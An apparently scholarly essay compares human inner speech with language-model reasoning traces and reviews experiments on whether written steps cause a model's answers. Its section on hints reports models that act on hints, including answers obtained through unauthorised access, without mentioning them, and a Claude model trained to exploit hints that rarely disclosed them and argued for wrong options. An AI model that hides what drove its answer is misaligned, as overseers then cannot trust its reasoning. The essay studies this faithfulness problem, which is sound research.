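The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in 1934 that inner speech begins as conversation. Jean Piaget had noticed that young children talk to themselves even when nobody is around, and he regarded this as immature communication that they outgrow. Vygotsky thought it was useful because it let children direct themselves with speech that had first been used to direct others. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* gives the example of children learning to tie their shoelaces, for which many cultures have rhymes about rabbits' ears. Other people guide the child at first, but later the child recites the instructions aloud, then mutters them, and eventually says them silently.

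*Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) reviews research on how talking aloud to oneself becomes silent. This speech is most common in the preschool years and has largely gone silent by age seven or eight, although there is little support for fixed ages at which it appears or disappears. People of any age can go through a similar change within a single task, talking to themselves while they struggle and stopping as they improve.

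Vygotsky also thought that speech changes as it moves inward. People talking to themselves already know what they are talking about, so they can leave out most of what a listener would need. "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes" may shrink to "supermarket". Psychologists call this condensed inner speech, and they use the term expanded inner speech when the sentences stay whole.

### Thinking about one's own thoughts

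The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez holds that animals and infants can think without language, but that people need it to think consciously about thoughts, for instance to ask whether one belief supports another. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, set out his 2018 argument in nine steps, which we can shorten to six:

1. To think consciously about a thought, a person must have that thought in mind in some conscious form.
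2. This form must be either language-like or image-like.
3. It must reveal how the thought is built from its constituents.
4. Images don't reveal this, but sentences do.
5. Mentalese sentences would reveal it, but they are not conscious.
6. The person must therefore use a sentence of natural language.

Bermúdez allows that a person could picture the sentence in writing or read it on a page, so it doesn't have to be inner speech.

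Bernués and Jorba reply that people reflect on their thoughts without inner speech. In one study, children aged four to six said how sure they were that certain toys were "blickets", an invented category. They became less sure when an expert disagreed, and the youngest responded much like the six-year-olds, although Vygotsky and later researchers think inner speech arrives at about six or seven. In another, children between two and a half and four and a half could judge how certain they were of an answer and ask for a clue when they needed one. But Bermúdez thinks language is required for considering how a belief is built from its constituents, and a child might be able to judge how sure they are of a belief without doing that.

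Experiments with adults test more directly whether reasoning depends on inner speech. Evans and Brooks (1981) asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from conditional premises while counting aloud, which interferes with inner speech. The people counting did no worse than a control group, and answered faster. In a later experiment, adults watched silent cartoons while repeating words they heard. The repetition made them worse at the task overall, but not especially worse at working out what a character believed. Bernués and Jorba consider the evidence on reasoning conclusive. It is strong evidence that people don't need to rehearse the sound of sentences to reason, but counting aloud might leave intact a form of inner speech that has words and grammar but no imagined sound.

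Bernués and Jorba also find a dilemma in the third step. Natural-language sentences are often ambiguous, and Bermúdez accepts that unconscious processes settle what they mean. But if those processes can supply the missing meaning, "supermarket" should do as well as the whole sentence. If the words themselves have to reveal the structure of the thought, ordinary sentences may not be explicit enough, and people would have to recite something like logical formulas to themselves. They also doubt the fourth step, because a person could check the inference about Ann, Bo and Cy by picturing the three of them in order of height.

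The extra words in a trace are useful even if the activations already settle what a sentence means, because each additional token gives the model another forward pass. Some models benefit even from rows of dots. But Bermúdez's argument doesn't show that a model needs words to examine its own reasoning, because it relies on Mentalese being inaccessible to consciousness, whereas later passes can access a model's earlier activations through attention.

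### People who reason with few words or none

Some of the best evidence that people can think without language comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people, S.A. and P.R., with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. Strokes had destroyed most of the language areas in the left half of their brains. Neither could name any pictures aloud. When asked to write the names instead, S.A. got 24 out of 60 right and P.R. got 2. Yet both came close to healthy participants when they judged whether a drawing of one character acting on another showed a plausible event. This judgement depends on who is doing what to whom, so the result suggests that people can represent roles and what fills them with very little language.

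Both of them still did well at matching words to pictures and recognising synonyms. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that many of the well-known patients who reason despite aphasia are like this. They have lost grammar, but may still have some inner speech. Patients who can't match single words to pictures or produce meaningful sentences do much worse on tests of reasoning.

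*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews further evidence from Baldo and colleagues, who found that stroke patients' language scores correlated with their scores on sorting cards and solving visual puzzles. In a larger study, patients with aphasia had disproportionate difficulty with puzzles that required reasoning about relations, not just matching patterns. But a stroke that removes the understanding of single words probably damages other abilities too, so these correlations don't show that losing language causes the poor reasoning. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a study of 17 people with global aphasia. Some had almost normal cognition and others were severely impaired, and the degree of impairment didn't depend on how well they understood speech.

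Some people without brain damage also report very little inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan, who call this anendophasia, compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. The low group did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but no worse at switching between tasks. According to Bernués and Jorba, people in the low group who talked aloud during the tasks did no worse than the high group. Buckner concludes that inner speech is one strategy among several, along with counting on fingers and using mental images. Machery's point applies here too, since people who notice no words might still be using sentences unconsciously.

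Sampling studies suggest that even people who talk to themselves often think without noticing any words. In Russell Hurlburt's method, a beeper sounds at random moments, and participants note what they were experiencing just before it. In a 2008 study of 30 students by Heavey and Hurlburt, inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the sampled moments. Unsymbolized thinking, in which people have a definite thought but are not aware of any words, images or other symbols, was about as common. The proportions varied widely from person to person. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suggest that unsymbolized thoughts are inner speech that stops at its earliest stage, when the speaker has formed the message but not yet the words. If so, people sometimes use language in thinking without noticing any words.

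Inner speech may matter more for some tasks than for others. Buckner cites an experiment in which adults who had to repeat sentences found it harder to orient themselves when doing so required combining the shape of a space with other cues. This fits Carruthers's 2002 proposal that language combines the results of specialised mental systems.

The evidence therefore counts against the claim that people need inner speech for reasoning in general. Some thinking may still take place in words, and the evidence doesn't show how someone who had never learned a language would think, since these patients and participants had all learned one. It is also weak evidence about whether language models need words, because the brain, unlike a standard transformer, can send later results back to earlier stages without generating words.

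### Language models in the role of inner speech

Buckner proposes that a language model could serve as inner speech within a larger system. He argues that a language model by itself lacks lasting memories of its own past, stable goals and a faculty like imagination, so it is a poor candidate for a complete mind. But it is good at describing problems in the vocabulary that human culture has developed, and other components could use those descriptions. He draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who argued that language helps a brain by, for example, extending memory, simplifying the environment and coordinating plans.

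Buckner's example is Inner Monologue, a 2022 system from Google's robotics researchers. In one test, a person asked it to move coloured blocks into bowls of a different colour. One component described the scene in English, and the language model wrote a goal, such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl, followed by the first action. Another component then checked whether the action had succeeded and added the result to the text. When the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system so, it proposed finding a lighter one. The words clearly serve a function in this system, because separate components communicate through them.

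In a second example, called Tree of Thoughts, a language model writes several possible next steps, evaluates them and searches for the best route. In a game where players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, GPT-4 solved 7.3 per cent of the puzzles unaided and 74 per cent with this method. Buckner also cites Prystawski, Li and Goodman, who attribute the benefit of intermediate steps to what a model has seen in training. A model may have learned how A relates to B and how B relates to C without ever having seen A and C together, and writing down B lets it connect A to C.

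Buckner's proposal may not cover reasoning models, because the same network writes and reads the trace. If the words in a robot's control loop are its inner speech, the thinker is the robot as a whole. In a reasoning model, the thinker could only be the network or the network together with its text. The comparison holds only if the forward passes do the thinking and the text coordinates them as speech coordinates the parts of a mind.

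Mann and Gregory, in *Might text-davinci-003 have inner speech?*, looked for inner speech in a 2022 model that predates reasoning models. They defined inner speech as internal representations with linguistic structure that an agent generates and can access. When asked, the model said it had inner speech, but it could have learned that answer from human writing. They therefore gave it tasks that people would usually solve by talking silently. When asked to name the first man on the moon but give only the last word of its answer, it replied "Armstrong". When asked for the last word of the second line of *Jingle Bells*, it replied "Bells" instead of "sleigh". It correctly judged that "dog" rhymes with "log", but wrongly denied that "shorten" rhymes with the invented word "lorten". It explained this by contrasting the words' vowels, but gave both vowels as "o".

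Mann and Gregory found "at best mixed evidence" and thought that only a very generous reading would credit the model with inner speech. The final-word tasks are also weak tests, since "Armstrong" is a likely reply whether or not the model first produces "Neil". A reasoning model could recite *Jingle Bells* in its trace and copy out the right word, and this would seem to meet their definition of inner speech if a trace hidden from the user counts as internal. The definition is therefore too weak to show that a trace plays the role that inner speech plays in people.

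Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's self-talk with children's. They chose GPT-4o because it doesn't generate a separate trace before it answers, and they wanted self-talk that didn't come from training in step-by-step reasoning. They told the model it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with blocks on the floor, and collected 509 remarks over eight trials. They sorted these into ten categories that psychologists use for children's private speech, such as plans, exclamations and commands to oneself. Across the categories, the model's proportions correlated at 0.93 with those from one study of 18 children and at 0.01 with those from another study of 32. The proportions from the two studies of children correlated with each other at only 0.13.

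Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, because the children in the first study could play freely, like the model, while those in the second had to build something specific. The high correlation may also be due in large part to one category, descriptions of the surroundings or task, which made up 48.8 per cent of the model's remarks and were much more common in the free-play study than in the other one.

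More importantly, the model had no blocks to move and was imitating a child, so the experiment couldn't show that its remarks guided its behaviour. In a second, exploratory test that comes closer to showing this, Liang and colleagues gave an older model lists of 100 to 300 items to recall. Without being asked to comment, it remarked on the difficulty and on ways of remembering, but it made no such remarks with lists of seven items. Children likewise talk to themselves more when a task is hard, but the researchers did not test whether the remarks improved the model's recall.

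### Hard sentences and long traces

People also slow down when a sentence is hard to understand, and Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, tested whether a reasoning model's traces lengthen in the same cases. One experiment used 114 pairs of sentences, such as "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion" and the simpler "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed", each pair with a question. The first is a garden-path sentence. Readers tend to assume at first that the secretary typed the memo, then have to reinterpret the sentence. For both versions, the right answer to "Is it true that the secretary typed the memo?" is "not necessarily".

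DeepSeek-R1's traces were typically 200 to 300 tokens longer for garden-path sentences than for the simpler versions. They were also longer for questions that people got wrong more often. The correlation between trace length and human accuracy was −0.54 for garden-path sentences and −0.60 for the simpler ones. These similar correlations suggest that trace length reflects whatever makes a question hard, not only the false start that a garden-path sentence causes.

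The difference was larger for comparative illusions, which seem acceptable at first but make no sense, such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did". The researchers paired this sentence with a version ending "than boys did". Across 48 such pairs, traces for the illusions were over 1,000 tokens longer on average.

However, the traces for the ordinary versions were also very long, most commonly around 1,000 tokens, with a second peak at around 3,000. The model often repeated itself word for word, and for some simple sentences it considered at length whether a verb had an object. English speakers understand such sentences without thinking about grammatical terms. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the model, trained on step-by-step mathematics, applies the same style to a task that people handle mostly by quickly anticipating the next word. So the traces tend to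 be longer for sentences that people find harder, but they contain much that a person would never say silently.

The model also made little use of some of what it wrote. When Marjanović and colleagues asked it to draw objects with text characters, it usually started over instead of improving its drafts, and its final picture often differed from the draft labelled final in its trace. This is like a person silently planning a sentence and then saying a different one.

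### Which differences bear on being a vehicle

| Feature | Inner speech | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Condensation | Often a word or fragment | Usually full sentences, sometimes thousands of tokens |
| Speed | Slow compared with the unconscious processing that continues around it | One forward pass per token, and no computation on the problem between passes |
| What remains if the words vanish | Often the gist | The prompt and the weights, if the cache vanishes too |
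| Who the words are for | The speaker | Later passes, and sometimes human readers |
| Access to one's own states | Disputed; perhaps only indirect evidence | Inference from earlier text, and attention to earlier activations |
| How it is learned | Conversation, then talking to oneself | Predicting written text, then training on reasoning |

Condensation makes it harder for inner speech to pass the test of structure. Someone who thinks "I need to get to the supermarket before it closes" may say only "supermarket" to themselves. Most of that thought must then have another vehicle, because the word has no parts that stand for the speaker, the need or the closing time. A trace that spells out "Ann is taller than Bo" can carry the whole proposition, so in this respect traces are better candidates for vehicles than much inner speech is. This advantage would shrink if traces became shorter and more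 fragmentary. Marjanović and colleagues found that gpt-oss's traces were already much more concise than DeepSeek-R1's.

The speed of inner speech or a chain of thought doesn't in itself affect whether it is a vehicle of thought. But a person can keep thinking between words of inner speech, whereas a model has to generate a token each time it runs another forward pass. The nearest equivalent to a wordless pause in a model is a stretch of filler tokens.

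A more important difference between inner speech and a chain of thought is what remains when the words are lost. A person who loses track of an inner sentence can often continue from the gist, so something besides the sentence must carry the thought. A model that lost both its trace and its cache would have to start again from the prompt, as in the whiteboard analogy. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that one model could take over another's conversation from the text and continue as if it had been there all along. This dependence on the text makes the trace a stronger candidate than inner speech on the test of cause. But the cache alone can also sustain the model's work, so this dependence doesn't show whether the tokens or the activations are the symbols.

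It matters little that a chain of thought has no listener, since the symbols on Fodor's tape have none either. Some philosophers deny that inner speech can contain assertions, because they think an assertion needs a listener, but a sentence can be a premise in someone's reasoning without being an assertion. Human readers become relevant if training shapes the words for them. R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's R1, wrote traces that were hard to read and switched between languages, so the company added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1. The readable text may therefore be partly a product of that reward, so it is weaker evidence that the model needs its steps to be in readable English.

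Access to one's own states doesn't bear on whether reasoning tokens are vehicles of thought, since Mentalese is supposed to be such a vehicle even though nobody can introspect it. Models can also produce self-descriptions unrelated to how they work. Comșa and Shanahan prompted a Gemini model without a hidden trace to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. The output described reading the poem aloud several times, which was impossible.

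Comșa and Shanahan found a better case by asking another Gemini model to write a sentence and then judge whether its temperature, the setting for how randomly the program samples tokens, was high or low. It correctly answered "low" after "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and "high" after a far stranger sentence, though it wasn't always right. They call this a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature caused the style of the text and the style led to the judgement. But any reader could have made the same inference from the text. Judging one's own state in this way is close to Carruthers's later account of how people know their own thoughts.

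Inner speech and chains of thought are learned differently, which matters for their content, at least if a symbol's history helps determine its meaning. A child's inner words come from conversations in which people already used them to direct someone's attention or answer a question. DeepSeek-R1 first learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, then learned to produce its traces over several rounds of training. In one round, DeepSeek went back to the original base model and trained it on about 600,000 examples of reasoning generated by an earlier version, along with 200,000 other examples.

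But this history doesn't settle whether the tokens pass the tests of processing and cause. A child could learn a rhyme about shoelaces in the way Vygotsky described and still recite it without following it. A model could depend on every step of its chain of thought even though it acquired its words quite differently.

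## Whether the written steps cause the answer

A model could write a chain of reasoning that has no influence on its answer, and the text would look the same as if it did. On Fodor's theory, two mental sentences about height cause a third because of their form, which mirrors their meaning. If the answer "Cy" was already fixed before the model generated "Ann is taller than Bo", that sentence would not meet this causal requirement, however well it supported the answer.

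*Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes steps that support an answer from steps that produce it. Someone who has to show their work for 4 + 7 may remember that the answer is 11 and only then write out steps, which justify the answer but didn't cause it.

A token in a trace could do one of three things:

- It could cause nothing, so that replacing it leaves everything afterwards the same.
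- It could have an effect that is unrelated to its meaning. Rows of dots help some models in this way, because each dot adds a forward pass.
- It could cause the step that its content supports. If a trace contains "604 + 40" and an experimenter changes 604 to 404, the total that follows should fall by 200.

A vehicle of thought has to cause the steps that its content supports. A good experiment therefore changes the written steps and predicts a particular new result. A changed answer alone is weak evidence that the model used the meaning, because damaged text might change the answer unpredictably.

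### Changing a number in an addition

Kang and colleagues chose the addition of two three-digit numbers because a model may be able to do it without writing anything, so it is unclear whether the written steps matter. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, to add step by step. They built 256 traces that shared one format and differed only in their numbers. To alter a trace, they swapped in numbers from the trace of a second problem with a different hundreds digit, such as 204 + 243 for 204 + 443.

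| Step | Trace for 204 + 443 | Trace for 204 + 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Summation 1 | 204 + 400 = 604 | 204 + 200 = 404 |
| Summation 2 | 604 + 40 = 644 | 404 + 40 = 444 |
| Summation 3 | 644 + 3 = 647 | 444 + 3 = 447 |
| Final 1 (states the sum) | 647 | 447 |
| Final 2 (repeats it as the number to output) | 647 | 447 |

To test Summation 2, the researchers replaced the 604 at the start of that step with 404 and checked the total the model produced next. It should be 444 if the model adds the numbers in front of it, but still 644 if the model gets the total some other way.

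On average across the five steps, the model gave the altered result 39.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 21.1 per cent at Summation 2 and about half at Final 1, where the model only has to copy the sum from the line before. Kang and colleagues infer that at least half the time the model had determined its answer independently of the trace. That inference is too strong, because they altered only one number. If the text reads "644 + 3 = 447", the model can still get 647 from the 644 and the 3, which are also part of the trace.

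Their further tests support this reading. The number 604 occurs twice in the trace, as the result of Summation 1 and again at the start of Summation 2. Changing only the earlier copy produced the altered total in 9.4 per cent of cases, changing only the later copy did so in 21.1 per cent, and changing both did so every time. Similarly, the final answer never changed when the researchers altered only the number in Final 2, but it changed in 99.2 per cent of cases when they also altered the number in Final 1.

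The result for the two copies is the best evidence in the paper that written steps can cause later ones through their content. Although the altered text falsely implies that 204 + 400 is 404, and the question still contains the right numbers, the model adds 40 to 404 and gets 444. This also counts against a private code for these numerals, since 444 is the ordinary sum of 404 and 40.

When the copies disagree, the model seems to rely on other support. Kang and colleagues also changed both earlier mentions of the first addition along with the later copy of its result, and the altered total appeared in 58.8 per cent of cases. They think that in most of the remaining cases the model calculates the intermediate total from the numbers in the question, which they count as justification and not as reasoning.

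### Four ways of continuing after an error

In those tests the model only had to produce the next number. Kang and colleagues also inserted an error at 12 positions in each of the 256 traces and let the model write freely after it, which gave 3,072 continuations. Two people labelled 60 of these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them. The last column of the table gives a made-up example for the trace above.

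| Continuation | Labelled by hand | Labelled by Claude | How it might look after 604 becomes 404 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 73.3% | 66.6% | The model questions the 404, works out 604 again and carries on |
| Follow-through | 3.3% | 11.7% | 444, then 447, and the answer is 447 |
| Recovery | 10.0% | 15.7% | 404 + 240 = 644, with an unexplained 240 that brings the total back |
| Override | 13.3% | 6.0% | The steps lead to 447, but the model then gives 647 |

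Kang and colleagues regard correction and follow-through as signs of reasoning, and recovery and override as signs that the model is justifying an answer it already has. Override is hard to explain if the written steps alone produce the answer. The researchers acknowledge that correction is ambiguous, because the model may have found an error in a local sum, or it may have already had the total and changed the text to match.

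Many earlier experiments inserted an error into the trace and took a right answer as a sign that the trace did not affect the answer. That measure is doubtful because models correct inserted errors at a high rate. A model that corrects an error and recalculates is using its trace, but it gives the same answer as a model that ignores the trace.

### When the test changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues suspected that an altered number makes the network switch to another way of getting the total. To test this, they left the token 604 in place and replaced its activations at a single layer with those for 404. The model mostly gave the altered total when the replacement was in layers 5 to 19, and mostly the original total when it was earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits the rest of the text, so a replacement after that check is not caught, and that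 by the last layers the model has already used the number.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the attention weights from 20 other, unaltered additions and imposed them on the model while it processed an altered Summation 2. The model gave the altered total 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when it computed its own weights. Imposing weights from 20 altered traces produced the altered total only 14.7 per cent of the time, so fixing the weights did not by itself cause the rise.

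This suggests that the model uses the 604 in an ordinary run but relies on it less when it is wrong. Researchers already knew that neural networks can repair themselves in this way. When someone disables one component, others may take over its work, so the component looks unimportant even though the network normally uses it. Kang and colleagues add that a small error in the text can be enough to cause such a switch, which affects whether the trace describes how the model got its answer.

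The evidence for this is strongest at Summation 2. Unaltered attention weights generally raised the share of altered results at other steps too, but at Final 1 both sets of fixed weights lowered it, perhaps because fixing the weights damages the computation. Subtracting a pattern of activation associated with doubt also raised the share at Summation 2, from 21.1 to 56.6 per cent. But the altered traces did not on average contain more of this pattern, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

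There may also be no single mechanism that the model uses in ordinary runs. The original and altered totals often both had substantial probability, which suggests that several routes to the answer were active at once. If so, removing one route could leave the answer unchanged even though that route had contributed to it.

A model may react to something in its reasoning trace that doesn't fit without recognising that anyone has altered the text. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large openly available models on traces, half of which they had altered. The models were only modestly better than chance at detecting changes when warned that someone might have changed the trace, and were at chance without a warning. Most of the changes cut, paraphrased or swapped text and, unlike the 404, introduced no plain contradiction.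 When told that one irrelevant step had been inserted, the models could find it in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases.

One way to reduce the problem is to have the model write the replacement text. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes generating new continuations from different points in a trace and comparing the answers they lead to. Because the new text is still something the model would plausibly write, the model should be less likely to repair it.

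### Steps that contribute little to the answer

If several steps can each lead to the answer, altering them one at a time will make all of them look useless. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a measure to avoid this. They alter a step by making small random changes to its numbers, cut the trace off right after it, add a phrase that makes the model answer at once, and record the probability of the answer that the full trace led to. They do this twice, with the earlier steps intact and with the earlier steps altered too. A step's score is

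TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|),

where TTS stands for True-Thinking Score. N is the difference the step makes when the earlier steps are intact, and S is the difference it makes when they are not.

Suppose a trace for 204 + 443 goes on to check that 647 − 443 = 204. If the earlier steps are intact, spoiling the check might lower the probability of 647 only from 0.98 to 0.96, so N is 0.02. If the earlier steps are spoiled, an intact check might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, so S is 0.40. The score is their average, 0.21. A test of necessity alone would have missed most of the check's contribution. Zhao and colleagues describe such a step as having an "or" relation to the others, whereas the steps of a calculation that needs all of them have an "and" relation.

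Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is close to zero. They tested eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, and the larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 per cent for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were passages in which the model checks its own work, the "aha moments" of the title. In two older models, 12 and 21 per cent of the self-checking steps scored below 0.005.

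The score can miss steps that prepare for later ones, because the model has to answer immediately after each step. Three lines into a 30-line proof, the model may have almost no chance of giving the right answer whether or not line three is correct. Line three then scores near zero, even if every later line depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect if this happens often. They call their method approximate and say it may not capture every causal path.

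They also removed steps from finished traces and asked the model for an answer. Removing the lowest-scoring half left accuracy nearly unchanged, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the remaining steps may contain the results of the deleted ones. Their training experiment answers it better. They trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the low-scoring half removed. On new competition problems it then wrote 488 tokens on average instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent.

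Whether a model uses a step also depends on the step's activations. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activations of decorative steps from those of steps with high scores. They then took cases in which a model had answered correctly despite an altered step, and added this direction to the activations of that step without changing the words in the trace. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed to a wrong answer in 55.0 per cent of these cases, compared with 4.0 per cent for a random direction.

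### Harder problems and weaker models

A model that can add three-digit numbers without writing can always get the answer without relying on its trace. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend more on their traces when problems are harder. For problems that a model had solved correctly, they inserted an error into one step of the trace, cut the trace off there and let the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu count as following the error.

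| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Difficult reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The comparison between subjects is imperfect because the kinds of error differed. Jia and Mu therefore also changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task, where Gemma followed the error 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for the same kind of change in school mathematics. The 40.9 per cent is probably too high, because human annotators found that 24 per cent of continuations followed the error in a random sample of Gemma's difficult reasoning problems, while the automatic labels gave 44 per cent. The annotators' rate was still higher than in their samples of the easier subjects.

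Among the continuations that reached the right answer, Jia and Mu tried to separate those that silently ignored the error from those that openly corrected it. They used a language model to label them, and the share it labelled as silent ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent depending on its instructions. It is therefore safer to rely on the share of continuations that followed the error.

A wrong answer after an inserted error is also weaker evidence than a predicted answer, because the error might only have confused the model. Jia and Mu found that words from the inserted step reappeared more often in the continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the model took up the content. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran a stricter test in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*. Their prompts list facts about invented words, and the model must follow a chain of two to six facts to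 answer each question, writing down the word it reaches at each step. For every step, they ran the model on a second prompt with one fact changed and copied the activations at the new word into the original run. They could work out beforehand which answer should follow.

Qwen3-4B gave exactly the predicted answer in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when the same activations were copied to a random place in the text. Changing the written word instead produced the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of cases, and the researchers conclude that editing text exaggerates how much a model relies on its steps. But copying activations at one layer leaves the original word in the text, where other layers may still use it, so 76.9 per cent could be an underestimate.

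The addition experiment gave the opposite result. Editing the text had less effect than replacing activations in the middle layers. One difference is that the 404 contradicts a sum right beside it, whereas a wrong invented word contradicts only a fact in the prompt. There may be no general rule about which method exaggerates the effect.

Harder problems don't always make a model rely more on its trace either. In the word-chain task, the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its written steps for longer chains, giving the predicted answer in 68.4 per cent of cases for chains of two facts and only 29.7 per cent for chains of six. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75 and 79 per cent at every length.

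### Hints that the trace leaves out

Altering tokens can't reveal a cause that the trace omits, so other experiments add a hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's trace mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. For more troubling hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

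Anthropic also trained Claude in settings that rewarded wrong answers matching a hint. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most settings it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. It often wrote arguments for the wrong option. Rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems made Claude mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

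*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that these results rule out the possibility that a question influences the answer only through the trace. The trace could still partly cause the answer. For example, a hint that favours option C may lead the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments may then lead it to choose C. The trace would then contribute to the answer even though it doesn't mention the hint.

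Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found evidence in three small models that a trace can transmit part of a hint's influence without ever mentioning the hint. They used a statistical method that separates a hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. They also argue that a short text has to leave out much of what happens in a network. With the hint about the professor, one model had close to a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in the form of hidden data or marked options, so incompleteness doesn't explain every omission.

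*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 newer, openly available reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are classified, as three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

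Anthropic noted that its questions were not hard enough to require a written trace. In a 2026 test of eleven models, Dhoot found that the models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They rarely followed hints that took some calculation to decode, and when they did, they wrote out the calculation. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, which evaluates AI systems, recommends thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that demand memory or planning than as an account of everything that influenced the answer.

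### What the experiments mean for the four views

The low figures for reliance on the trace depend most on easy tasks. A model can add 204 and 443, solve many school problems or take up a professor's suggestion without writing anything, so it can ignore an altered step and still succeed. The high figures don't depend on easy tasks in this way. When a model follows a written 404 even though it could easily have found the right number, a lack of alternatives is a poor explanation. Decorative steps are an intermediate case. They also occur on competition problems, but the score may undercount steps that only become useful later.

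The experiments support the view that the written sentences are the symbols of thought, but only for some sentences. Defenders of this view can accept decorative steps, since people working on paper also write lines they don't need. Override is more of a problem for them, because the model reaches one number in its text and answers with another. Something other than the written conclusion led to that answer, and by Fodor's rule it needs its own vehicle.

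Hints missing from the written steps are no surprise if tokens are machine state, because a state doesn't have to record what caused it. But the experiments count against stronger versions of this view. A token with no content could not make the next total fall by exactly 200, and a token in a private code would be unlikely to do so by the rules of ordinary arithmetic. These findings cover numerals and invented names in simple tasks, so they do not settle whether a phrase like "let me reconsider" has its usual effect.

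The experiments that leave the text unchanged give the strongest support to the view that the symbols are in the activations. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed the activations at a written word to match another word, the model usually answered as if the text had contained that other word. This suggests that the activations are the more immediate cause, though a defender of written thought could compare the intervention to making someone misread a note. In an ordinary run, the activations at the word come from the word, and altering both copies of 604 changed the total every time.

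The comparison with inner speech fits how models drop or override their written steps on easy problems, as people do when they already know that 4 + 7 is 11. GPT-OSS-20B also corrected about two-thirds of the inserted errors, much as people can catch a slip in their silent arithmetic and carry on. But this view doesn't clearly predict how often an altered step should change the answer. Written steps could be optional on one problem and necessary on another, so neither a low rate nor a high one would count against it.

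## How much reasoning happens without written tokens, and what that takes from the trace

GPT-OSS-20B often reached the right three-digit sum after experimenters had corrupted one of its written steps, partly because it could do the addition without that step. If models can manage without a trace only on problems this small, that does little to weaken the view that written sentences are the symbols of thought. The harder the problems that models can solve without writing, the weaker that view becomes.

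### Three minutes of human work

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. They worded the prompts and restricted the output format so that the models could not generate reasoning tokens before answering. They then estimated how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. For each model they fitted a curve relating success to this human time and found the time at which the model succeeds on half the questions. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes.

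Their other measure of a question's difficulty is the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. With no trace, GPT-5.5 can answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens by this measure about half the time. It doesn't follow that GPT-5.5 runs through o3-mini's steps in its activations. It may know a shorter route or remember more, and some of o3-mini's tokens may have been unnecessary.

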